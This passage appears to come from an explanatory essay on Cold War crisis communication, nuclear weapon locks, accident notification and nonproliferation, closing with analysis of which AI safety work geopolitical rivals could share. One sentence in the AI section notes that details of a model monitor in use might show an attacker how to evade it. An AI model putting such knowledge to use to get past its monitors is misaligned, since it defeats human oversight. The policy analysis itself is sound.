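Later leaders used the hotline more deliberately to apply pressure. During the war between India and Pakistan in December 1971, Henry Kissinger and his aide Alexander Haig drafted a hotline message to Moscow for President Nixon. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that its purpose was "to keep up the pressure". Nixon stressed in the message that time was short if the two countries were to avoid "consequences neither of us want". He was using the shared danger to give the Soviet Union a reason to restrain India, its partner.

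Simon and Simon, in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, examined President Carter's six hotline exchanges with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Carter started all six, and none took place during a crisis that could plausibly have led to war between the superpowers. In March 1977 he used the line to answer an angry letter about arms control. The Soviets took any hotline message very seriously and were shocked to get one about a negotiation. Brezhnev replied through ordinary channels, and Soviet officials privately asked Carter not to do it again. In September 1979 Carter wrote about the "discovery" of a Soviet brigade in Cuba. His advisers had told him that the problem was an oversight by American intelligence, because the troops had been there since 1962.

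The harshest exchange followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. On 28 December 1979 Carter sent what he later called the toughest message of his presidency, demanding that Soviet troops withdraw. UPI (1979) reported that a reply arrived early the next morning. The Politburo had approved the text, which is in the Wilson Center's *Excerpt from the Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo Meeting* (1979). Brezhnev insisted that Afghanistan had invited the troops, complained about Carter's "immoderate tone" and advised the United States to help stop armed incursions into Afghanistan from outside. Carter then went on television and called the reply false.

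Simon and Simon argue that leaders had treated the hotline as an island of trust, with an unwritten rule to write calmly, privately and only in emergencies, and that Carter's messages weakened this rule. They infer much of this from the emotional tone of the letters, which is open to interpretation, but one piece of evidence doesn't depend on tone. In December 1980, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to send a hotline warning against a Soviet invasion of Poland, and noted in support that it had been used in non-crisis situations before. If leaders come to expect warnings about ordinary disputes, they have less reason to treat a new message as urgent.

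### The false alarm of November 1979

The false alarm at the American air-defence command on 9 November 1979 was a better test of the accidents agreement than any of these disputes, because it resembled what the negotiators had imagined in 1971. Robert Gates, then on the staff of the National Security Council, later described what Brzezinski had told him about that night. Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

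The documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) include no American notice to Moscow under the 1971 agreement. The Soviet leaders surely read about the alarm in American newspapers, though their intelligence services may have noticed it earlier. Washington could argue that it owed them no notice, because Article 3 covers unidentified objects that might create a risk of war, and the air-defence command had concluded within six minutes that there were no objects. The Soviet Union could hardly have known of that conclusion while American planes were taking off.

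Brezhnev did not use the hotline either. His ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought an oral message to the State Department on 13 November, and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance (1979) forwarded it to Carter the same day. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and said that such errors must be ruled out, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He was especially troubled by reports that nobody had told the president or the secretary of defence. He said the world could come to the brink without American leaders knowing it.

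American officials disagreed about Brezhnev's motives. In *Memorandum From the Military Assistant to the President's Assistant*, Odom told Brzezinski that the message was "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". NATO was due to decide in December whether to put new American missiles in western Europe, and Odom expected Moscow to use the alarm to bring anti-nuclear protesters into the streets. He wanted a sharp reply. He was suspicious of Brezhnev even though he took false alarms seriously himself. Five weeks earlier, the Pentagon had called him at four in the morning with a false report of a missile launch off Oregon, and he told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling".

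Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet policy, saw little sense in looking for hidden motives. In a State Department memorandum (1979), he asked whether Americans wouldn't also be worried if they learned of a similar Soviet alarm. He added that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. When Odom reported Shulman's argument that there was no reason to send another protest, Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin.

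The sharp version went out anyway, because Vance approved it by accident and, although he reportedly disliked it, didn't want to reopen the matter. On 4 December a fairly junior State Department official told the Soviet embassy that Brezhnev's message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviets replied later that month that they had not meant to start a polemic and had acted out of "profound and natural concern". By then Washington had briefed its NATO allies on the alarm. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) asked American diplomats to stress how well the safeguards had worked, and warned that Moscow might use the incident to derail the missile decision.

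Odom had some evidence for his view, since the Soviet news agency TASS was making the same points as Brezhnev within two days. But a government can be frightened by an accident and also use it, and nothing in these documents shows that Brezhnev's alarm was feigned. His complaint was mostly reasonable. In June 1980 American computers twice more gave false warnings of Soviet missiles. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip, although the chip did not fail again when engineers tested it. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown warned Carter to expect more false alerts, but trusted human judgement to stop them from causing a disaster.

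The 1971 agreement seems to have played little part in any of this. After the June alarms, Dobrynin and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, again had to ask what had happened. The air-defence command did make its system safer, for instance by getting a separate computer for tests. It had requested one before the November alarm, but there was no money for it. The command made these changes because of its own failures and pressure from Congress and the press. Article 1 had more or less left each side to make such improvements on its own.

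The Soviet Union was more forthcoming about an accident of its own. On 3 October 1986 an explosion in a missile tube set fire to the *K-219*, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda. According to press reports at the time, Gorbachev informed President Reagan before Moscow announced the accident publicly the next day. The submarine sank on 6 October. This prompt notice was in the spirit of Article 2, but Gorbachev had other reasons for it. He was about to meet Reagan in Reykjavik, his government had been badly criticised for its silence after the Chernobyl reactor accident that April, and the US Navy would soon have found the burning submarine anyway.

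### Later agreements, and what still works

The two navies made a more practical agreement in May 1972. Their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other at sea, and a collision could have started a fight that neither government wanted. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement they promised to stay out of each other's formations, to keep surveillance ships at a safe distance and to stop practising attacks on each other. Naval officers also met every year to go over complaints. Captains could apply these rules without asking anyone about the state of relations between Moscow and Washington, which was not true of the hotline. (The broader Prevention of Nuclear War agreement of 1973 was a promise to consult in a crisis.)

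In 1987 the two governments agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals, connected by their own satellite links. According to the State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1987), the centres were to exchange routine notices and leave crises to the hotline. They began work in April 1988 by announcing missile launches, including those that Article 4 of the 1971 agreement required. Later treaties added notices about inspections and large exercises. Either side may send extra information as a gesture of goodwill.

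All four arrangements were still in force in January 2020, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. That was before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so it doesn't show how well each link works in 2026. The risk reduction centres were still in use in November 2024, when the Pentagon confirmed that Russia had given notice through them shortly before firing a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Leaders have also continued to use the hotline to apply pressure, as President Obama did in October 2016 when he warned Vladimir Putin against disrupting the American election with hackers.

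### Did these measures reduce the danger?

A sceptic can argue that these agreements merely recorded a wish to avoid war that both governments already had. Both had proposed better communications before the Cuban missile crisis. The 1971 agreement let each side decide for itself when most of the promises applied, and both sides used the hotline only when it suited them. Neither agreement would have held back a leader who wanted a war, and such a leader could have used the hotline to deceive the other side.

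But governments that want to avoid a war also need a way to communicate quickly. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a way out in 1962 and still had to wait hours for each other's letters. The cable has to be laid, the teleprinters exchanged and the translators trained before a crisis starts. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* is probably the best evidence that this preparation was worthwhile. Neither that message nor any other known case proves that the hotline prevented a war, and in the *Liberty* case the Soviet Union might well have waited to see what the planes did anyway. The routine launch notices may have done more good than the famous exchanges, since a warning officer who expects a missile test is less likely to mistake it for an attack. This is hard to confirm because there is no record of the mistakes the notices prevented.

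The evidence that the agreements made either side trust the other is much weaker. Schelling thought that the act of setting up the hotline built some confidence, because both governments showed each other, and themselves, that they understood the need to talk in an emergency. If so, not much of that confidence was left by November 1979. The line had been open for sixteen years and the accidents agreement had been in force for eight, but Brezhnev's complaint about an accident still looked like propaganda to Odom. The agreements had required so little of either side that a Soviet Union planning to dominate Europe would have had as much reason to sign them as a peaceful one, which makes Odom's reaction less surprising.

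The hotline was also physically vulnerable. Schelling had hoped it could help end a nuclear war as well as prevent one, but in 1991 the strategist Desmond Ball concluded that the line would probably not survive long enough to keep the two capitals connected throughout a nuclear exchange.

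## Will a state help its rival make dangerous technology safer?

Article 1 of the 1971 agreement left each superpower responsible for its own nuclear safeguards. But a missile fired by a rogue officer would land in the other country, so each government had a selfish interest in its rival's safeguards. The United States had already acted on that interest in the early 1960s by telling the Soviet Union about a new lock for nuclear weapons.

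### A lock for the bomb

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. The earliest were little more than combination locks. Some interrupted a circuit in the weapon, others blocked the cavity through which nuclear material had to pass to start the reaction, and still others kept people out of the control panel. Later models allow only a few wrong guesses, and the most advanced disable the weapon after that.

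According to the computer scientist Bellovin (2004), the United States originally wanted the locks because of its own allies rather than Moscow, though they also keep out enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops. The United States had stationed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, where an allied government might have seized one. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending weapons there until plans for the locks were under way. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it.

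Six months later John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The United States shared the idea and basic designs but withheld the engineering that would have shown how its warheads worked, which was easy to do while the locks were so simple. The Soviet Union developed a similar system, but it is unclear how much American hints contributed. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to deny local commanders control of nuclear weapons.

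Explaining a lock to a rival doesn't ensure that the rival will use it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, said that the US Air Force feared losing its launch codes in a war and kept them all set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a missile, but the codes could have been set to zeros without ever being used.

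### Why some transfers worked

The United States has not always helped rivals make their nuclear weapons safer. In the early 1990s China asked for help with locks for its nuclear weapons, and the Clinton administration refused because it thought an explanation would reveal too much about American weapon design. Yet in the same decade American and Russian weapons scientists worked together to secure Russia's warheads and nuclear material. An accident in either country would have been a disaster, so fear of accidents can't explain the difference.

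In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tries to explain when states help their rivals make dangerous technology safer. He compares American attempts to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding finds that the outcome depends on whether a state wants a safer rival, how complex the technology is, and how much the two sides' experts trust each other.

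A state can help a rival adopt a simple safety technology mostly by sharing the idea. A weapons laboratory that hears about a coded switch, for example, can build one without meeting its inventors. A modern permissive action link (PAL) is harder to share because it sits deep inside the warhead and is tied to its other electronics. Engineers can't explain how to fit one without also discussing the warhead, so each side risks exposing secrets. The experts have to work out together what they can safely say, which is much easier if they already know each other.

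American and Russian scientists had begun to build such a relationship before the Soviet Union collapsed. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The American relationship with China was thinner. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer eager to learn from a pre-eminent United States. Contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories began in earnest only in the 1990s and had broken down by 1999 amid American accusations of nuclear espionage.

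Hecker's description also suggests an explanation other than trust. Russia already had an advanced arsenal and would have learned little about bomb design from American locks, whereas China might have learned a lot. Washington could have refused China for that reason even if the scientists had trusted each other completely. There are few cases, all of them American decisions, so it is hard to separate the effect of trust from the effect of how much the recipient stood to gain.

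A state can share less than the whole technology. In the 1970s French scientists described their work on nuclear weapon locks to American colleagues, who told them when they were on the wrong track. France was an ally, but the method could work with a rival because the recipient develops the technology itself. American officials decided that the law did not allow them to share the locks with Pakistan, and the Pakistanis worried that an American lock might contain a hidden kill switch. The United States instead supplied helicopters, night-vision equipment and training to protect Pakistan's weapons from theft.

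### The case against making a rival safer

A safer weapon is easier to deploy. Kennedy paused shipments of weapons to Europe, and the prospect of fitting them with locks let the shipments resume. The locks made each weapon less dangerous but also allowed the United States to disperse more of them. A government that helps its rival make its weapons safer may therefore face more weapons, or more of them on alert.

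The earlier technology race example shows when this matters. A 0.1 chance of disaster lowered a lone racer's payoff to 2, less than the 3 that each state got from mutual restraint. If the two states share safety methods and cut the chance to 0.04, the expected loss falls to 0.8, so a lone racer gets 3.2 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. If fear of disaster had been holding both states back, they may now race and get 0.2 each instead of 3. But if they were already racing, sharing raises their payoffs from −1 to 0.2. Safety help is therefore most dangerous when fear is restraining a state, and most useful when the rival will go ahead regardless. By 1962 the Soviet Union was building up its missile force with or without American locks, which made the American decision easier.

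Use has to grow a good deal to cancel a large gain in safety. If a lock cuts the daily chance of an accident by 80 per cent, a state would have to keep its weapons on alert for five times as many days to face the same risk as before. But this assumes that the lock works against every kind of accident, and a permissive action link (PAL) doesn't. It can stop a rogue officer, but not a president who mistakes a false alarm for an attack and sends the right code. If locks give leaders the confidence to keep more missiles ready to fire, they could reduce unauthorised launches and still make a mistaken war more likely.

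The effect on threats is harder to predict. A leader whose weapons are securely locked may be bolder in a crisis because there is less danger of losing control. But brinkmanship frightens a rival only if events might get out of hand, so each escalation should also frighten the rival less. Both sides might then escalate further until the risk was as high as before.

Safety knowledge may also have military uses, as the Clinton administration feared with China. A state can avoid most of this problem by telling its rival about a principle that the rival can apply by itself, but this helps little if the hard part is the engineering.

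### Chernobyl

The Soviet Union treated even accidents at nuclear power stations as secrets, although power stations seem a better subject for cooperation than nuclear weapons. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. The authorities evacuated the nearest town the next day but told other countries nothing. Radiation alarms went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden on the morning of 28 April, and Moscow issued a short statement only that evening.

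Secrecy had also harmed the people running the reactor. A test at another plant in 1983 had shown that lowering the control rods into a reactor of this type could briefly raise its power instead of reducing it. The Chernobyl operators did not know how dangerous this could be.

By September 1986, governments had agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to inform others promptly, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if an accident at a civil facility may send significant radiation across a border. It doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily. A government still has to judge whether the radiation is significant, much as it had to use its own judgment under the 1971 agreement. But fallout is harder to hide than a radar fault, and Sweden had just shown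 that a neighbouring country could detect it.

The operators went further in May 1989, when companies and agencies that ran nuclear plants in both blocs founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators at a meeting in Moscow. Engineers from other operators visit a plant, watch people at work and give its managers a confidential report. These visits pass on practical knowledge that a published design leaves out. The operators had a strong reason to take part because another Chernobyl anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power everywhere, and most of them weren't competing for the same customers. The Cold War was also ending, so the association doesn't show that bitter rivals would have opened their plants to each other in 1962.

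### What could rivals share about AI?

A state that makes its rival's AI safer may also make it more capable. A PAL, the lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, doesn't make the bomb more powerful. But reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's ratings of its answers, makes the system both better behaved and more useful. The risks of cooperation therefore depend heavily on the topic. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) sort four areas by whether joint work could advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets or allow sabotage.

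| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: confirming claims about an AI system or its hardware | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software for research | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
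| Evaluations: tests of ability and safety | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the safest thing for rivals to work on together because they consist mostly of what everybody already knows. Rivals could agree, for example, on what counts as an AI incident and who should be told about one. Working together on verification is nearly as safe. A method for checking how much computing power a developer used doesn't improve the developer's system, and both sides are more likely to trust a method they designed together. But one side could hide a flaw in the method and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Inspectors in a data centre might also see more than they came to check, such as its security systems.

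Evaluations are riskier to share because testers have to get the best performance out of a system to find out how much harm it could do. Telling a language model to "think step by step", for instance, made it much better at many tasks. A rival that learns a new technique like this can use it for any purpose. Tests of whether a system could help build a biological weapon also draw on knowledge about weapons, and they let anyone who wants such a system measure their progress. Rivals could more safely compare tests for false or biased answers, or share the software that runs the tests while keeping the sensitive questions secret.

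RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is more cautious. It accepts the lesson of the PALs, that the United States may want to keep a competitor safer for its own benefit, but suggests that avoiding technical cooperation may be safer. It favors talks on incident reporting and procedures for managing risk. That would exclude most joint work on verification, a serious drawback if the two countries ever want an agreement that either could check.

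Bucknall and colleagues rank the areas by risk and leave the benefits to later research. A common definition of an incident is safe to share largely because it gives the rival so little, which was also true of the 1971 agreement. A state that feared its rival might lose control of an AI system would be more reassured to know that the rival could train systems to follow instructions reliably. But such systems would also be more useful to the rival's army and companies.

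*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more optimistic. This research agenda has more than 100 contributors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. It holds that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often has "little to no competitive cost". That claim seems too sweeping. The agenda's priorities include harder tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and rivals can agree that such tests are important without wanting to exchange them. It also describes doubts about reliability as a leading obstacle to the use of AI agents, systems that act with some independence. If so, better safety methods would speed up the deployment of agents, as the locks did for nuclear weapons in Europe.

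Some of the agenda's other topics look easier to share. One is filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data so that the model never learns it. According to the agenda, this is the hardest safeguard to remove from a model that anyone can download. A rival that adopts a filter gains little power, because filtering takes abilities away, although a detailed list of what to remove could itself be sensitive. Another candidate is systems that monitor a model from outside. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could cooperate on evaluating these without the risks of testing the models directly. Such a monitor is perhaps the closest thing in AI to an early PAL, because a developer can explain the principle without handing over the model. However, the details of a monitor in actual use might show an attacker how to get past it.

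*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state would benefit from a rival losing control of superintelligence, and that joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail. But the United States would not have benefited from an unauthorised Chinese launch either, and it still refused to share its nuclear weapon locks with China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) applies Ding's finding to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI", which would face the same problem if they were so complex that experts from both states had to work closely together.

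American and Chinese AI researchers have some history of working together. China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign author. RAND warns that later cooperation may depend on experts staying in contact now. In nuclear security, that contact has become unofficial. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition derailed the official exchanges, but that American and Chinese experts met in July 2026 at a centre outside Beijing that their countries had opened together ten years earlier.

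## Why did the superpowers cooperate against nuclear proliferation?

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, because each came to think it had more to fear from new nuclear states than to gain by arming its friends. Sharing safety devices had been awkward because it meant giving a rival useful technology, but cooperation against proliferation did not require that. Agreement still took most of the 1960s, partly because the two governments feared different countries.

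### Germany and China

In the 1950s both superpowers helped nuclear weapons spread. The Soviet Union helped China plan a plutonium complex and promised it a sample bomb, then began to withdraw its aid in 1959 without delivering either. The United States stationed so many nuclear weapons with its European allies, under such loose arrangements, that congressional inspectors in 1960 found American control dangerously weak.

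Proliferation posed some of the same dangers to both superpowers. In early 1961, CIA analysts expected that a new nuclear state would prompt its rivals to get nuclear weapons too, and that each additional nuclear state would raise the chance of "irrational and desperate action" in a crisis. A small nuclear power might also start a war that its protector would have to finish.

Moscow worried most about West Germany. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and West Germany still refused to accept the country's post-war borders. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations later said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but that a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war.

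President Kennedy worried most about China. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, report that he thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". He expected China to be America's main antagonist by the end of the decade. But Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because China would remain far more vulnerable to American weapons than the United States would be to Chinese ones. Kennedy probably never saw Johnson's study.

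Because the two governments had different fears, a trade seemed possible. In January 1963 the veteran diplomat Averell Harriman wrote to Kennedy that they could reach an understanding on both countries. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) reports that Harriman thought this common concern could support joint action to "compel China to stop nuclear development".

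### Asking Khrushchev about China

Kennedy raised the subject of China with Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961, without success. He tried again in 1963, when the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing was much worse. In April of that year the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, sent the Pentagon a list of ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. The list included propaganda, a blockade, sabotage by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, and a strike with a tactical nuclear weapon. The chiefs thought that open force was unrealistic if the United States acted alone, but that China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated.

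In May, Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy proposed a private exchange on the subject to Ambassador Dobrynin, but Dobrynin refused to discuss it. In July, Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a test ban. Kennedy instructed him to say that even a small Chinese nuclear force "could be very dangerous to us all", and to find out whether Khrushchev would act against it or accept American action.

Khrushchev evaded a question about China at his first meeting with Harriman. Harriman (1963) reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. Later in the talks, Khrushchev denied that a nuclear China would threaten the Soviet Union. He said that having the bomb would make China "more restrained", because whoever lacked nuclear weapons shouted the loudest.

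This was probably not his whole opinion. A State Department intelligence report written soon afterwards judged that Soviet leaders were "clearly against" a Chinese bomb, although they showed little sign of concern. But Khrushchev was competing with Mao for the leadership of world communism, and a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow. Joining the Americans in threatening a socialist country would have confirmed what Mao was saying about him, so he had reason to refuse even if he shared Kennedy's fear.

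Khrushchev did accept a milder form of pressure on China. After three days in Moscow, Harriman admitted in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State* (1963) that he had pressed the subject of China "without anything to show for it". But he had come to suspect that Khrushchev wanted the test ban to isolate China. A *Pravda* editor had told him that if "all 130 countries" signed, China would face great pressure from the developing world, where it was competing with Moscow for support. The treaty, signed on 5 August, banned tests everywhere except underground. Two days later, China's envoy in Warsaw complained to his American counterpart that the treaty would help the nuclear powers consolidate their monopoly, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963).

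American officials kept looking for stronger measures. In September 1963 they discussed a commando raid on China's nuclear sites with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy doubted that aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could reach the sites without being shot down. Bundy approached Dobrynin again a year later, also without success, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

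### The NATO fleet

The Soviet Union had a further reason to refuse. The United States was promoting a multilateral force, a fleet of missile ships under NATO control that would give West Germany and other allies some say over nuclear weapons. Both governments wanted to keep West Germany from becoming an independent nuclear power, but they disagreed about how the fleet would affect this. Bundy told Dobrynin that it would tie West Germany to NATO and discourage any "adventurous notions", while the Soviets thought it would bring the Germans closer to a bomb of their own.

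Kennedy was prepared to give up the fleet in return for help with China. Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved. At a meeting that autumn, Rusk teased the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the Soviet Union had "slept with China" and could hardly complain if the United States held hands with "Miss Germany".

The fleet failed mainly because it had too little support within NATO. West Germany was the only large ally that strongly supported it, and in December 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the others to agree. Two years later Rusk and Gromyko settled the underlying dispute by agreeing on what a treaty would say. It would forbid the nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, but it would not mention weapons that stayed under American control on allied soil. The Soviet Union got its assurance that no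 German would control a nuclear weapon, while the United States kept its weapons in Europe and offered its allies a NATO committee to discuss them.

### The treaty of 1968

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical draft treaties to the disarmament conference in Geneva, with the article on inspections left blank. Moscow wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect West German plants, while several western European governments preferred to rely on inspectors from their own atomic energy community. Under the compromise in the next drafts, the IAEA would verify the European inspectors' work.

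The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It recognises as nuclear states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to build or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections to verify this. In return, it keeps the right to civil nuclear technology, with help from those that have it. The nuclear states promise not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and disarming. The first superpower drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and the treaty gained an article on it because the non-nuclear countries insisted. That article sets no deadline and provides for no inspectors. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary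 events threaten its supreme interests.

Seven weeks after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The US Senate delayed its vote on the treaty until the following March, then approved it. The invasion had worsened American opinion of the Soviet Union, but the United States still had reason to keep West Germany and India from building nuclear weapons.

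### Moscow asks, Washington declines

By 1969 the two superpowers had reversed roles over China. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites, and received a discouraging answer.

The Soviet Union raised the subject again during the SALT arms talks. Smith (1970), in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, told President Nixon that his team would soon discuss accidental launches and "provocative attack". His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, had called for measures against a war provoked by a third party, for example a country that fired a missile at one superpower and let it blame the other. At first Semenov's only concrete suggestion was to restrict where missile submarines could patrol.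 That summer he proposed that the two governments act together to stop such an attack and retaliate jointly if it happened.

Nixon turned this down. He was already looking for an opening to China, and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, saw the proposal as an offer of an alliance against Beijing. Agreeing would have prevented that opening and encouraged the Soviet Union to treat China as it liked. Britain and France were also third nuclear powers and would hardly have welcomed a superpower pact to punish provocation. American negotiators were wary even of cooperating on accidents. In May 1970, according to a State Department telegram, Washington had them revise a statement so that it would not imply "joint systems" for dealing with an accidental launch.

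A provocative attack would have endangered both countries, so the proposal may have been sincere. But it would also have strengthened the Soviet Union against China, just as the American soundings in 1963 would have strengthened the United States. Each government proposed joint action when China was its most pressing problem and refused when it could gain by staying out. When Nixon learned in June 1970 that the limited arms agreement Moscow had in mind would restrict missile defences to guarding against attacks by third countries, he wrote "very significant! China" on the memorandum, according to the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

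### The suppliers and South Africa

The superpowers found it easier to agree on which nuclear exports to allow. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that used plutonium from a research reactor supplied by Canada. France and West Germany were offering other countries plants that could produce material for bombs. A supplier that refused such a sale might lose it to a less careful competitor.

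In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that the spread of the bomb depends largely on competition among nuclear suppliers. Without a cartel to regulate sales, more suppliers enter the market and buyers can play them off against each other. In her account, the United States and the Soviet Union blocked this route to the bomb. From 1975 they met privately with the other main suppliers in London, and in 1978 the group, by then fifteen countries, published common rules for nuclear exports. The rules were voluntary, but they gave a supplier that followed them more reason to expect that its competitors would too.

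South Africa tested the superpowers' cooperation more directly. In early August 1977 the Soviet Union told President Carter that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert, and asked for help in stopping it. American intelligence examined the site and reached a similar conclusion. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany pressed the South African government for an explanation. On 23 August Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test. South Africa closed the site but continued its weapons programme, and built six bombs before dismantling them around 1990.

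NTI's *New Interactive Timeline Demonstrates Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation* presents the episode as proof that adversaries can find common ground on a hard security problem. They did, but the circumstances were favourable. The Soviet Union was already arming South Africa's enemies, so it gave up nothing by opposing a South African nuclear test and could embarrass the West by publicising it. The United States, with more influence in Pretoria, had the harder task. Still, Moscow was willing to warn its main rival, and Washington was willing to act on the warning, even while they backed opposite sides in Angola.

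### Who had to be forced?

Many writers describe the NPT as a bargain, in which most countries agreed not to build the bomb in return for technology and a promise of disarmament. Others call it a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that the bargain and the cartel depend on each other. The superpowers can coerce a few determined states but not dozens, so most states have to comply willingly, and most will do so only if they expect someone to stop the rest.

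In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose twenty states could build a bomb, and each new nuclear state reduces each superpower's security by 2. Stopping *n* states together places a burden of *n*²/4 on each superpower, because threats and favours become more burdensome as they multiply. Stopping a fourth state adds 1.75 to this burden, which is less than the 2 in security it preserves, but stopping a fifth adds 2.25. The superpowers will therefore stop four states at most.

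Now suppose that three of the twenty countries want the bomb whatever happens, and the other seventeen want it only if others are getting it. The outcome then depends on whether the seventeen expect the superpowers to stop the three. If they do, they stay out, the burden on each superpower is only 2.25, and there are no new nuclear states. If they doubt it, all twenty want the bomb, the superpowers can hold back only four, and the other sixteen get it.

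To cooperate against proliferation, the superpowers had to trust each other not to exploit the arrangement. If the United States had pressed its allies to give up the bomb while the Soviet Union armed its own, the United States would have lost friends and gained nothing. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it in private, sometimes hid it, and put the burden on other states. They think the two could have pushed a treaty forward in the 1950s, but that each still saw advantages in letting selected friends have the bomb. France and China became harder to control as they became nuclear powers, which made those advantages smaller and so reduced the temptation to defect in this prisoner's dilemma.

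Coe and Vaynman examine the negotiation of the treaty and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join it or broke its rules. They find support for the model's predictions and conclude that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced proliferation. Earlier statistical studies had found little effect. The effect is hard to establish because many members might have stayed non-nuclear anyway. But if the model is right, the threat of enforcement matters even where it is never used, because it assures governments that their neighbours will not arm, and this effect would not show up in a count of how often the superpowers punished states.

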